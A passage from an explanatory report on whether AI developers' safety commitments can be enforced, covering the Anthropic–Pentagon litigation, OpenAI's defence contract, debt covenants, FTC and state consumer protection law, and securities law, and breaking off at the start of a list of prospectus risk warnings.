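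The California judge, Rita Lin, found that officials had wanted to make an example of a company that criticised them. She noted that the Pentagon had continued to negotiate with Anthropic after calling it a threat. But she wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the government's military judgement from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the designation and described the danger to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

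In September, the D.C. Circuit majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that a supplier will manipulate a product so that it stops performing a function. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had no remote off switch, but the judges reasoned that it shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. They also found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused to accept a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

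Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive or subversive acts, not a supplier's open insistence on restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the government's demands and risking the same label.

The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The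 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### What OpenAI agreed instead

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The agreement permits use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had resisted. But OpenAI said it had kept red lines similar to Anthropic's, and published parts of the contract to show how.

The contract bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is narrower than Anthropic's prohibition, because existing policy regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when the parties signed it, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its policy.

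The first version of the surveillance term mostly required compliance with existing law. After public criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that the parties had added a ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" could allow the use of data that an agency collects incidentally.

OpenAI also relied on practical controls. It would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep its safety software in place, and involve engineers with security clearances. If these controls work as described, OpenAI may be better able to notice a breach than Anthropic was, even though OpenAI's contract forbids less. Outsiders cannot check this because the work is classified.

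### When the customer is a government

Anthropic's refusal shows that a company will sometimes enforce a covenant even when waiving it would be far more profitable, though Anthropic had written the restriction itself and regarded it as part of its mission.

The refusal also shows how weak usage limits are against a government. A company that cannot see into classified systems may never learn that its customer has broken the limits. If it does, it would normally have to bring a breach of contract claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to stop. The government can also usually end its contracts at its convenience, and it has powers that no ordinary customer has, such as the supply chain designation.

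Supporters of the government consider this appropriate. The America First Policy Institute argued in a brief to the D.C. Circuit that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war. It added that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. A military has reason to worry that a software supplier might object in the middle of an operation.

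That worry more clearly justifies choosing another supplier than punishing Anthropic, which had disclosed its limits in advance and offered to help with the transition. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, the Pentagon can buy a different model for the uses Anthropic refused. A general ban on AI in autonomous weapons would need legislation, because a usage limit can keep out only one company's product.

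### Lessons from sustainability-linked debt

Companies already borrow money on terms that depend on their public promises. In a *sustainability-linked* loan or bond, the interest rate changes if the borrower misses a target, such as a cut in carbon emissions. Investors have bought hundreds of billions of dollars of this debt, so it offers much more evidence about how such terms work than the few contracts in AI do.

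Contractual covenants work when the target is clear and the result is measured honestly. The Italian energy company Enel promised bondholders that it would emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour by 2023, but it emitted 160. The interest rate on the affected bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points, a common penalty in this market. The bondholders didn't have to sue or prove that the extra emissions had hurt them.

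However, the penalties are often too small to change borrowers' behavior much. On a $1 billion bond, a rate increase of 0.25 percentage points costs the borrower $2.5 million a year. Adjustments on loans are often only about 0.05 points, or $500,000 a year on the same amount. In *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022), Kölbel and Lambillon found that many issuers of sustainability-linked bonds saved more from the lower interest rates investors accepted than they would owe for missing their targets.

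Borrowers can design the bond to shrink the penalty further. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a 2022 World Bank paper by ul Haq and Doumbia, examined two ways to do this. A borrower can set the target date shortly before the bond matures, so that it pays the higher rate only briefly, or reserve the right to buy the bonds back early.

Lenders don't always push for stricter terms. In 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned banks about weak targets and conflicts of interest in sustainability-linked loans. Some banks had set goals for how much of this lending they would do, and their staff could earn more for meeting those goals. This gives bankers a reason to accept an easy target so that a loan qualifies.

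Lenders would face the same temptation with safety covenants. They could advertise a loan as "safety-linked" even if the company was certain to pass the required test and would hardly notice the penalty for failing.

### The sample promise as a covenant

Suppose the sample company borrows $10 billion and agrees to this clause:

> Until the Company has repaid the loan, it shall not release a model more capable than any it has released before unless the Evaluator has first certified to the Lender that it tested the model and found the Company's stated safeguards in place. If the Company breaks this covenant, it shall pay the Lender $400 million within ten days.

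Skipping the test would still earn the company an extra $300 million and cost it $50 million in reputation. If the lender has a 90 percent chance of collecting, the expected payment is $360 million and the total expected loss is $410 million, so the breach would be unprofitable. It would be profitable only if the chance of collection fell below 62.5 percent.

A rise in the interest rate might survive a legal challenge more easily than a lump sum, because it looks like a price rather than a punishment. The usual 0.25 points would cost the company $25 million a year, or $125 million over five years. With the reputational loss, the total would be $175 million, too little to deter the breach. To deter it, the rate would have to rise by more than 0.5 points, and the loan would have to forbid early repayment for those five years.

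All of this assumes that the lender wants to enforce the covenant. The company could instead offer the lender $60 million for permission to release the model early, whereas the lender would get nothing if the company kept its promise. After the payment and the reputational loss, the company would be $190 million better off than if it waited. It would still gain at any price below $250 million.

Raising the agreed payment from $400 million to $4 billion would not prevent this bargain, since a company with a waiver never makes the payment. The two sides can find a price whenever

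company's gain − its loss of reputation > lender's own expected loss from an untested release.

If skipping the test adds one chance in a thousand that the company collapses and the lender loses everything, the lender's expected loss is $10 million, and it would sell a waiver for any price above that. If the same release also carries one chance in a thousand of doing $1 trillion of damage to the public, the expected public loss is $1 billion, more than three times what the company would gain. That loss does not affect the negotiation because neither party would bear it.

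The contract could make a waiver harder by requiring the consent of someone who does not profit from early releases. An independent foundation could hold that right as a named third-party beneficiary, much as it could hold a golden share. Requiring 90 days' public notice of any waiver would also make waiving more damaging to the company's reputation and use up the three months the company hoped to gain.

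Spreading the right among many customers would add only limited protection, because the company could put a waiver in the terms for using the new model. Customers who wanted the model would click to accept, so the company wouldn't have to negotiate with them individually. If 1,000 customers could each claim $400,000 and 950 accepted the waiver, the company would owe $20 million instead of $400 million.

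## Consumer protection law and deceptive promises

A covenant protects the public only if the lender or customer who holds it chooses to enforce it. A consumer protection agency can act without being party to a contract, and a company cannot buy a waiver from it as it could from a lender. In the United States, the main such agency is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, 2018). Private citizens cannot sue under section 5, but every state has a similar law, and many of these allow private suits.

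### What counts as deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test in a policy statement that lawyers still treat as the starting point. A *deceptive practice* has three elements:

1. A company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

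The FTC does not have to show that a statement actually misled anyone. It does not hold a company responsible for every foolish reading of its words, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. The FTC judges the overall impression, so accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline.

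The FTC generally ignores *puffery*, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but whether a claim counts as puffery depends on its context. The agency once rejected a puffery defence from a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the advertisement made extravagant claims that buyers might well have believed.

Unfairness is a separate violation that does not require the company to have made any statement. Under the test quoted in Antitrust Law Developments' *Civil Government Enforcement*, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. For example, the FTC (2025) reports that it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition after its system allegedly led staff to accuse innocent people of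 shoplifting.

Releasing an untested AI model might be an unfair practice even if the company had promised nothing. But the FTC would have to show that serious injury was at least likely, which is hard when the danger is a small chance of a catastrophe. To prove deception, it would only have to show that the company made a misleading statement that matters to buyers.

### Are AI commitments already enforceable?

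Four days after the White House announced its July 2023 commitments, the law firm Kelley Drye (2023), in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"*, argued that the FTC could already enforce them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Senior people from the companies publicly agreed to the commitments at the White House, and some of the companies repeated them on their own websites.
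2. Some of the commitments are specific enough to enforce now, such as testing models internally and externally and reporting what they can and cannot do.
3. The FTC can act against a company that makes a promise to consumers in any medium and then fails to keep it, even if the promise was to follow voluntary principles.
4. The FTC looks at the overall message to an ordinary consumer, so cautious wording doesn't necessarily protect the company.
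5. The FTC can therefore enforce the commitments.

The third premise has strong precedents. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, voluntary programmes that governed transfers of Europeans' personal data to the United States. A promise about future models is a harder case, because many of these companies had made a false statement about the present by advertising a membership they had let lapse.

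It is also unclear whether AI companies make their promises to consumers. A White House ceremony is aimed mainly at officials and journalists, and most readers of a safety framework are specialists, who would notice its qualifications. A different body of law covers statements to investors. The FTC would have a much stronger case if the company repeated the promise on the page where it sells the model. The customers needn't be households, since the FTC has also acted for small businesses that bought AI products.

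The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, meaning that they matter to buyers, but most of its precedents concern the buyer's own safety. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon mainly protects people who may never use the model, and the company could argue that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because of such a test. The FTC could respond with a survey or with evidence that customers pay more for tested models. Testimony from a hospital whose purchasing rules require outside testing would be especially persuasive.

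Vague wording is the main weakness of the second premise. Kelley Drye concedes that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave the companies "wiggle room". Wang and colleagues' two scorers often disagreed about whether companies had kept these commitments. Some of that disagreement could help the FTC, which can hold a company to any reasonable reading of its words unless they are too vague to amount to a claim at all.

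The hardest question is whether the promise was false when the company made it or the company only broke it later. If executives never meant to pay for the promised outside test, the promise was deceptive from the start, although the FTC would need documents or witnesses to prove it. If they meant it and later changed their minds, customers who bought before the change were told the truth about the company's plans. The promise becomes misleading once the company abandons it but leaves it on display.

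Customers who signed up before an AI company changed its commitments have a weaker complaint than users in privacy cases, because they can usually cancel if they dislike an untested model. In 2004, the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, with renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. Gateway had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it already held, which customers could not take back.

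### How privacy promises became enforceable

The FTC built much of American internet privacy law by holding companies to promises they did not have to make. Its first such case was against GeoCities, which gave people free web pages if they answered questions about themselves. According to CBS News' *FTC Hits GeoCities On Privacy*, the company had said it would not release details such as users' income, education or marital status without permission, but the FTC accused it of giving those details to advertisers.

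GeoCities settled in August 1998. The FTC announced that the company would post a prominent notice of what information it collected, why, and who would receive it. GeoCities would also get parents' consent before collecting information from children aged 12 and under. These duties went further than the company's original promise, but they bound only GeoCities. The FTC reported that one commissioner, Orson Swindle, voted for the order but said he would not necessarily support imposing the same requirements on other websites.

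Facebook's case shows how severe the second stage can be. In 2011, the FTC accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled without a fine by accepting a consent order, which made later breaches punishable. The order, which became final in 2012, prohibited misleading statements about privacy and required outside audits every two years for 20 years.

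In 2018, the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, and in July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. It also had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and Mark Zuckerberg had to personally certify compliance.

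Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement as too lenient, partly because it did not change Facebook's business model. Investors seemed untroubled, since the share price rose when news of the amount leaked. The required audits had also failed to expose the problem. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective in a report on the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned of the data transfer during that period. An order requiring an outside evaluator for AI models could fail in the same way.

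### Why a first breach costs little

Facebook paid $5 billion for violating an FTC order, because Section 5 provides no fine for an initial deception. The FTC must first issue a complaint and hold a hearing at least 30 days later, after which it can order the company to stop. Only a company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty, set by statute at up to $10,000 per violation. Inflation adjustments had raised that limit to $53,088 by 2025. At the 2019 limit of $42,530, $5 billion equals the maximum penalty for about 118,000 violations.

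For decades, the FTC made first breaches more expensive by asking federal courts to order refunds under section 13(b) of the Act, which mentions only injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that section 13(b) does not authorise them. The decision overturned an award of about $1.3 billion in a case about payday loans. The FTC now relies more on other routes to money, as Dynamis LLP's *Federal Trade Commission* explains, and each has a limit:

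- **Rules.** The FTC can seek penalties for knowing violations of its formal rules, according to the American Bar Association's *The FTC's Punctuated Equilibrium*, which gives telemarketing and children's privacy as examples. It has no rule on testing AI models.
- **Refunds after an order.** The FTC can first win an administrative order and then ask a court for refunds, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This can take years.
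- **Decisions against other companies.** If the FTC has ruled in a contested case that a practice is deceptive, it can seek penalties from any company that knowingly does the same thing. Consent orders do not count.

That last route could matter a good deal, because one contested ruling on a false testing promise would expose every other AI developer to fines. However, AI companies have so far preferred to settle. The think tank TechFreedom found 13 consumer cases involving AI on the FTC's website in March 2026, none of which appeared to have produced a decision on the merits (*Deceptive AI Policy Statement*, 2026).

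The FTC can still ask a court for an injunction against deception, but the obvious way to end a deception is to tell the truth. If the sample company had dropped its outside test, a judge might order it to correct its website but leave it free to release the model.

### AI cases so far

In September 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against deceptive claims and schemes involving AI. The agency has brought more such cases since. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the later outcomes.

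| Company | What it allegedly claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | $193,000 and limits on future claims |
| Evolv | Its AI scanners reliably detected weapons in schools | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | Ban on unsupported claims |
| NGL Labs | AI filtered bullying out of its anonymous messaging app | $5 million; ban on offering such apps to under-18s |
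| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate | Ban on false or unsupported claims |
| FBA Machine | AI software would earn buyers a substantial income | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Air AI | Buyers of its business packages would earn large sums | $18 million judgment |

The two largest judgments were against schemes that promised people an income, where the FTC could rely on its business opportunity rules. Where the claim was about accuracy or safety, the company usually paid little or nothing and agreed not to make the claim again without evidence. The Evolv case is probably the closest to one about frontier AI safety, because schools relied on its scanners to keep children safe. But the FTC alleged that the scanners worked less well than advertised, which it could check against actual results. It did not have to decide whether Evolv had followed its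 own safety process.

None of the cases on the FTC's January 2025 list or in DiResta's review enforces a frontier developer's safety commitment. Kelley Drye predicted in 2023 that the agency "probably will" enforce such commitments. The FTC has apparently never brought such a case, so the lack of examples doesn't show that one would fail, but the threat has become less credible each year.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the current administration also directed the FTC to review past investigations and orders, and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. The original complaint had treated the tool as unlawful because customers might misuse it, but the FTC now concluded that this potential for misuse was not a violation of section 5.

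Rytr had not broken a promise, and the FTC continues to pursue companies that lie about what their products do. The case matters mainly because it shows that the FTC can undo even a final order. Section 5 lets it reopen one whenever it thinks changed conditions or the public interest require it. A friendly Commission can therefore cancel a consent order, which the company cannot do alone. TechFreedom noted that the agency had only two of its five commissioners in March 2026, both from the president's party.

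### The 2026 proposal on steering AI outputs

On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would apply its power over deception in a new way, to companies that steer their models towards undisclosed ideological goals. President Trump had required the statement in an executive order aimed partly at state AI laws.

According to the proposal, AI companies market their systems as tools that try to give the best possible answer, so customers expect truthful and accurate output. A company that trains its model to pursue a different goal without disclosing it is therefore likely to deceive them. Inside Privacy (2026) lists examples such as changing outputs to advance an ideology, to respond to political pressure or to avoid liability under a state law. Ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology generally do not count as deception. The company's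 motive is irrelevant, and according to Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026), clear and conspicuous disclosure is the only safe harbour.

Safety training also steers a model away from what some users want. A chemist may ask a lawful question about a toxin and get a refusal or a deliberately incomplete answer. Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the FTC's proposal exempts refusals to produce content that the Constitution doesn't protect, and limits imposed for cybersecurity. He argues that nothing in the law of deception justifies treating these differently from other undisclosed goals. Many refusals to answer biology or chemistry questions might fall outside both exemptions, since the Constitution protects much technical information.

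A developer could reduce this risk by telling users prominently that its model withholds some dangerous information. Disclosing this only in a long safety framework on another page would probably not be enough. The FTC has never punished a company for neglecting its safety commitments, but if it adopted the proposal, it could challenge a company for adding safeguards without sufficient notice.

Critics have raised several other objections:

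- **Thin evidence.** The proposal relies on slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which Sayyed considers puffery. It also cites a finding that people accept over 90 percent of AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this shows people rely on AI, not what they believe about its training.
- **No neutral baseline.** Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) explains that developers must choose which answers to reward before a language model is useful, so there is no unaltered version to return to.
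- **Free speech.** The same groups compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to carry a disclaimer if it thinks their editors put ideology before accuracy.
- **Discrimination.** The National Consumer Law Center, in NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, objects to the idea that removing bias from a system deceives its users.

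The objection about slogans could also apply to safety commitments. If "Meet your thinking partner" implies a promise about how a company trains its models, then "we build AI safely" could imply one about how it tests them. A future Commission could use the current Commission's reasoning to enforce safety slogans that most lawyers now dismiss as puffery.

Comments on the proposed policy statement closed on July 31, 2026. It was still a proposal in mid-August, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would not bind the courts. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency issues.

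### State laws

State attorneys general have what Kelley Drye calls "virtually identical" powers over deception. Unlike the FTC, some can obtain fines for a first offence. California's limit is $2,500 per violation, so many violations can bring a large total penalty. The state took Johnson & Johnson to trial over misleading statements about the risks of pelvic mesh implants and won penalties that came to about $302 million after an appeal.

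States have started to apply these laws to AI. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. In June 2025, Utah sued Snap, alleging among other things that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot, My AI. Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI under its consumer protection law in January 2026.

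The most important precedent for corporate promises is *Kasky v. Nike*. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of using sweatshops, and the company defended its factories in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued in 1998, alleging that these statements were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where the First Amendment protects many mistaken statements.

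In 2002, California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Kasky. It treated Nike's statements as commercial speech, which gets less protection, because Nike was a seller making factual claims about its own operations to likely customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it without deciding the question. Nike settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to a labour monitoring group, so no court ruled on whether its statements were true.

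Under the decision, an AI company's safety policy could count as commercial speech in California even if the company published it to influence officials and journalists, as long as it makes factual claims about how the company tests its products. A sincere promise about future conduct is less clearly a factual claim.

Kasky sued on behalf of the public without claiming that he had lost anything. Fewer people could bring his case today, because Proposition 64, which California voters approved in 2004, requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. A customer who paid for a model because of the sample promise might still qualify, but fear of the model would not be enough.

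Several families have added consumer protection claims to lawsuits over harm to young chatbot users. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that it had marketed its GPT-4o model as safe while concealing known failures, and that it had cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch before a rival. OpenAI denied responsibility. In another case, a federal judge in Florida let a deceptive practices claim against Character.AI proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

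The allegation about GPT-4o's testing closely resembles a breach of the sample promise. But these families sued because they had suffered a terrible loss, and their strongest claims were about negligence and defective products. A broken safety promise can be useful evidence in such a suit. Without an injury, few private individuals have enough at stake to sue over a skipped test.

### The sample promise on a sales page

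If the sample company prints its promise on the page where customers subscribe to its models, breaking the promise may be deceptive, depending on what the company tells customers and when.

| What the company does | Is it likely to be deceptive? |
|---|---|
| Makes the promise with no intention of keeping it | Yes, if someone can prove the intention |
| Skips the test and leaves the promise on the page | Yes |
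| Deletes the promise quietly the night before the launch | Uncertain, especially for customers who had already relied on it |
| Announces that it has dropped the test, then releases the model | Probably not for new customers |
| Has the test done, ignores a bad result and says nothing | Yes, because it promised that the evaluator would find the safeguards in place |

In the simplest case, the company skips the test, leaves the promise up, and earns its extra $300 million. The FTC cannot fine it for a first offence. If the company has a million subscribers who pay $20 a month, refunds for three months would come to $60 million, assuming the FTC could get them at all. After the refunds and the $50 million loss from damage to its reputation, the company would still be $190 million better off.

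If the company is already under a consent order that forbids false statements about testing, and a court counted each of the million subscribers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $53 billion. A court would be unlikely to impose anything like that, but a 5 percent chance of paying a tenth of it has an expected cost of $265 million. The loss of reputation brings the total to $315 million, just enough to make the breach unprofitable.

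The FTC could also write the sample promise into a consent order, requiring the company to obtain an outside test before each release for 20 years, much as it required audits at Facebook. However, the FTC would first have to catch the company in a deception and want that remedy, which seems unlikely while the Commission is under orders to avoid burdening AI.

### The incentive to promise less

A company can avoid most of this liability by publishing vaguer statements, for example by replacing the sample promise with "We are committed to rigorous testing and work with outside experts where appropriate." Almost nothing the company did would clearly contradict this. Customers might still find it reassuring, but the FTC would have to show that they took it to mean a test had taken place.

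A disclaimer offers less protection when it is less prominent than the promise it qualifies. A company that advertises "independently tested" in large type cannot rely on a line in its terms of service that allows exceptions. In a safety framework, the qualification can be as prominent as the promise. Anthropic, for example, calls the safety goals in its roadmap "not hard commitments", and few readers who saw that phrase could claim that the company had guaranteed those goals.

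A company can also announce that it is changing its policy. The announcement largely protects it from deception claims over future sales, though it at least gives customers and journalists a chance to react. FTC staff warned in February 2024 that quietly rewriting terms of service could be unfair or deceptive, but they were mainly concerned with companies that wanted to use customers' data in new ways.

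Companies face the least risk under section 5 when they say nothing about their practices, so the law can be hardest on those that tell the public the most. An omission can be deceptive, but usually only if it makes something else the company has said or sold misleading. A developer that has never mentioned outside testing therefore faces little risk if it does none, while a developer that promises to test every model and misses one may have to defend itself.

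Nike's behaviour suggests that legal risk can discourage companies from making public statements. After the 2002 Kasky ruling, Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public, citing the case. It resumed publishing in 2005, after the settlement, with a report that named its supplier factories. Some companies will still accept the legal risk because safety claims attract customers and staff, and a large buyer may insist on specific answers before signing a contract.

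Privacy law eventually prohibited companies from saying nothing about their practices. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information from its residents to post a privacy policy and follow it. A website could still write a vague policy, but it could no longer avoid liability by having none.

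## Securities law and safety statements made to investors

A company can lower its risk under consumer protection law by saying little about how it tests its models, but it loses much of the freedom to do so once it sells shares to the public. It must file a *registration statement* with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the securities markets. The main part, the prospectus, describes the company's business and chief risks. Investors who lose money because the description was misleading can sue, and many lawyers will take such cases for a share of the winnings.

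### Two ways for investors to sue

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, covers almost anything a company says that could affect the price of its securities, including in a blog post or an interview.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | People who bought or sold while the statement distorted the price |
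| State of mind | The company is liable even for an honest mistake | Investors must show intent to deceive, or recklessness |
| Cause of the loss | The company must show that something else caused the fall in price | Investors must show that the falsehood caused it |

Suppose a prospectus states that an outside evaluator has tested every model the company sells, but the evaluator never finished one test and nobody in management knew. The company could be liable under Section 11 but probably not under Rule 10b-5. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape Section 11 liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, so they have a reason to ask for the evaluator's report before the offering.

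Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. If a false statement caused the price to fall 10 percent below the midpoint of that range, buyers could claim up to about $6.1 billion under Section 11. But the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that Section 11 protects only people who bought shares registered in the offering. Buyers will have difficulty tracing their shares to the offering once employees and early investors start selling theirs in the same market.

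Rule 10b-5 also applies to private companies when they sell shares. Neither Rule 10b-5 nor Section 11 requires a company to tell investors everything they might want to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements only if it makes something the company said misleading. Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that SEC rules require in a registration statement.

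### Materiality, forecasts and opinions

A false statement creates liability only if it is *material*, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. A 1 percent chance of an accident that would destroy a $100 billion company is an expected loss of $1 billion, so investors would probably want to know about the risk. Harm to the public counts only if and as far as investors would care about it, for instance because it could lead to lawsuits or lost customers.

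Congress gave *forward-looking statements*, such as forecasts and plans, legal protection in 1995. A listed company is not liable to private investors for such a statement if the company identifies it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could change. If the warnings are missing, investors must still prove that the company actually knew the statement was false. The sample promise describes what the company will do in future, so this protection may well cover it.

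However, the 1995 law excludes initial public offerings, so a company going public must rely on an older, less certain doctrine. Under that doctrine, judges may find that specific warnings kept a forecast from misleading investors.

Companies can also be liable for opinions. *Omnicare* (2015) concerned a pharmacy company that said it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker does not hold it or leaves out facts that seriously undermine it. A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" could therefore be liable if it did not mention that its evaluator disagreed.

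### How courts treat corporate ideals

Investors have often sued companies for failing to follow their published values, and have usually lost. Hewlett-Packard promoted its code of ethics while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was allegedly breaking it. He resigned in 2010 after an investigation into his expenses and his relationship with a contractor, and the share price fell. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled against the investors who sued. It called the code "inherently aspirational" and noted that a different ruling could turn any breach of a company's ethics code into securities fraud.

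In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), an appeals court applied similar reasoning to statements about following the law. The health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare rules. In 2016, regulators temporarily barred it from enrolling new Medicare patients because of serious violations. The court found the statements too generic for investors to rely on and described the company's code of ethics as a textbook example of puffery.

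Boeing's statements about the 737 MAX were much more specific. After a MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already found that the plane's flight-control software posed a safety issue, and Boeing was redesigning it. A second MAX crashed in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2022, Boeing settled with the SEC for $200 million and its former chief executive settled for $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. A federal judge in Chicago also let investors pursue part of a fraud case.

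The closest precedent for a promise of outside testing is the SEC's case against the Brazilian mining company Vale. A dam at one of Vale's iron mines collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits while telling investors in its sustainability reports that all its dams were certified as stable. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million. Investors could check whether a dam had been honestly certified much more easily than whether Hewlett-Packard valued integrity.

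In both the Boeing and Vale cases, the company had allegedly described the safety of something particular while holding information that pointed the other way. The context also mattered. "As safe as any airplane" might sound like ordinary boasting in an advertisement, but investors took it more seriously weeks after a crash. An AI company's wording would probably fare as follows:

| Statement to investors | Likely treatment |
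|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Puffery |
| "We have procedures for testing our models" | Probably too generic, as in Cigna's case |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | Misleading if the company doubts it or omits strong contrary evidence |
| "An outside evaluator tested every model we sell" | Misleading if untrue |
| "We will not release a model until an outside evaluator has tested it" | Misleading if the company does not mean it, or has already stopped doing it |

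### The SEC's cases on AI claims

The SEC has brought several cases over false claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had said its drive-through system eliminated the need for people to take orders, when most orders still needed human help. The company paid no fine. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of the shopping app Nate of raising more than $42 million by passing off the work of human contractors as AI.

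These defendants allegedly claimed to have technology they lacked, and none of the cases concerned a safety commitment. But the cases show that the SEC will compare a company's statements about AI with what its systems actually do. The SEC does not need to prove that investors lost money, and it can ask a court to bar executives from running listed companies.

The SEC can also learn of hidden breaches from whistleblowers. When a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the agency pays the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects. An engineer who knew that a company had faked an outside test might therefore earn more by reporting it than by staying quiet.

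### Mission and risk in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus contains both aspirations and checkable claims. Ortutay quotes the sentence "We strive to help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI, which is an aspiration like Hewlett-Packard's. The founders make a more definite claim in their letter. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, they write that Anthropic withheld its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". If internal records showed that Anthropic delayed the model mainly because it was short of computers, investors could argue that the letter was misleading.

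Most of the prospectus's discussion of safety consists of warnings. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, about 30 percent of the filing, as Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes. Anthropic warned investors that:

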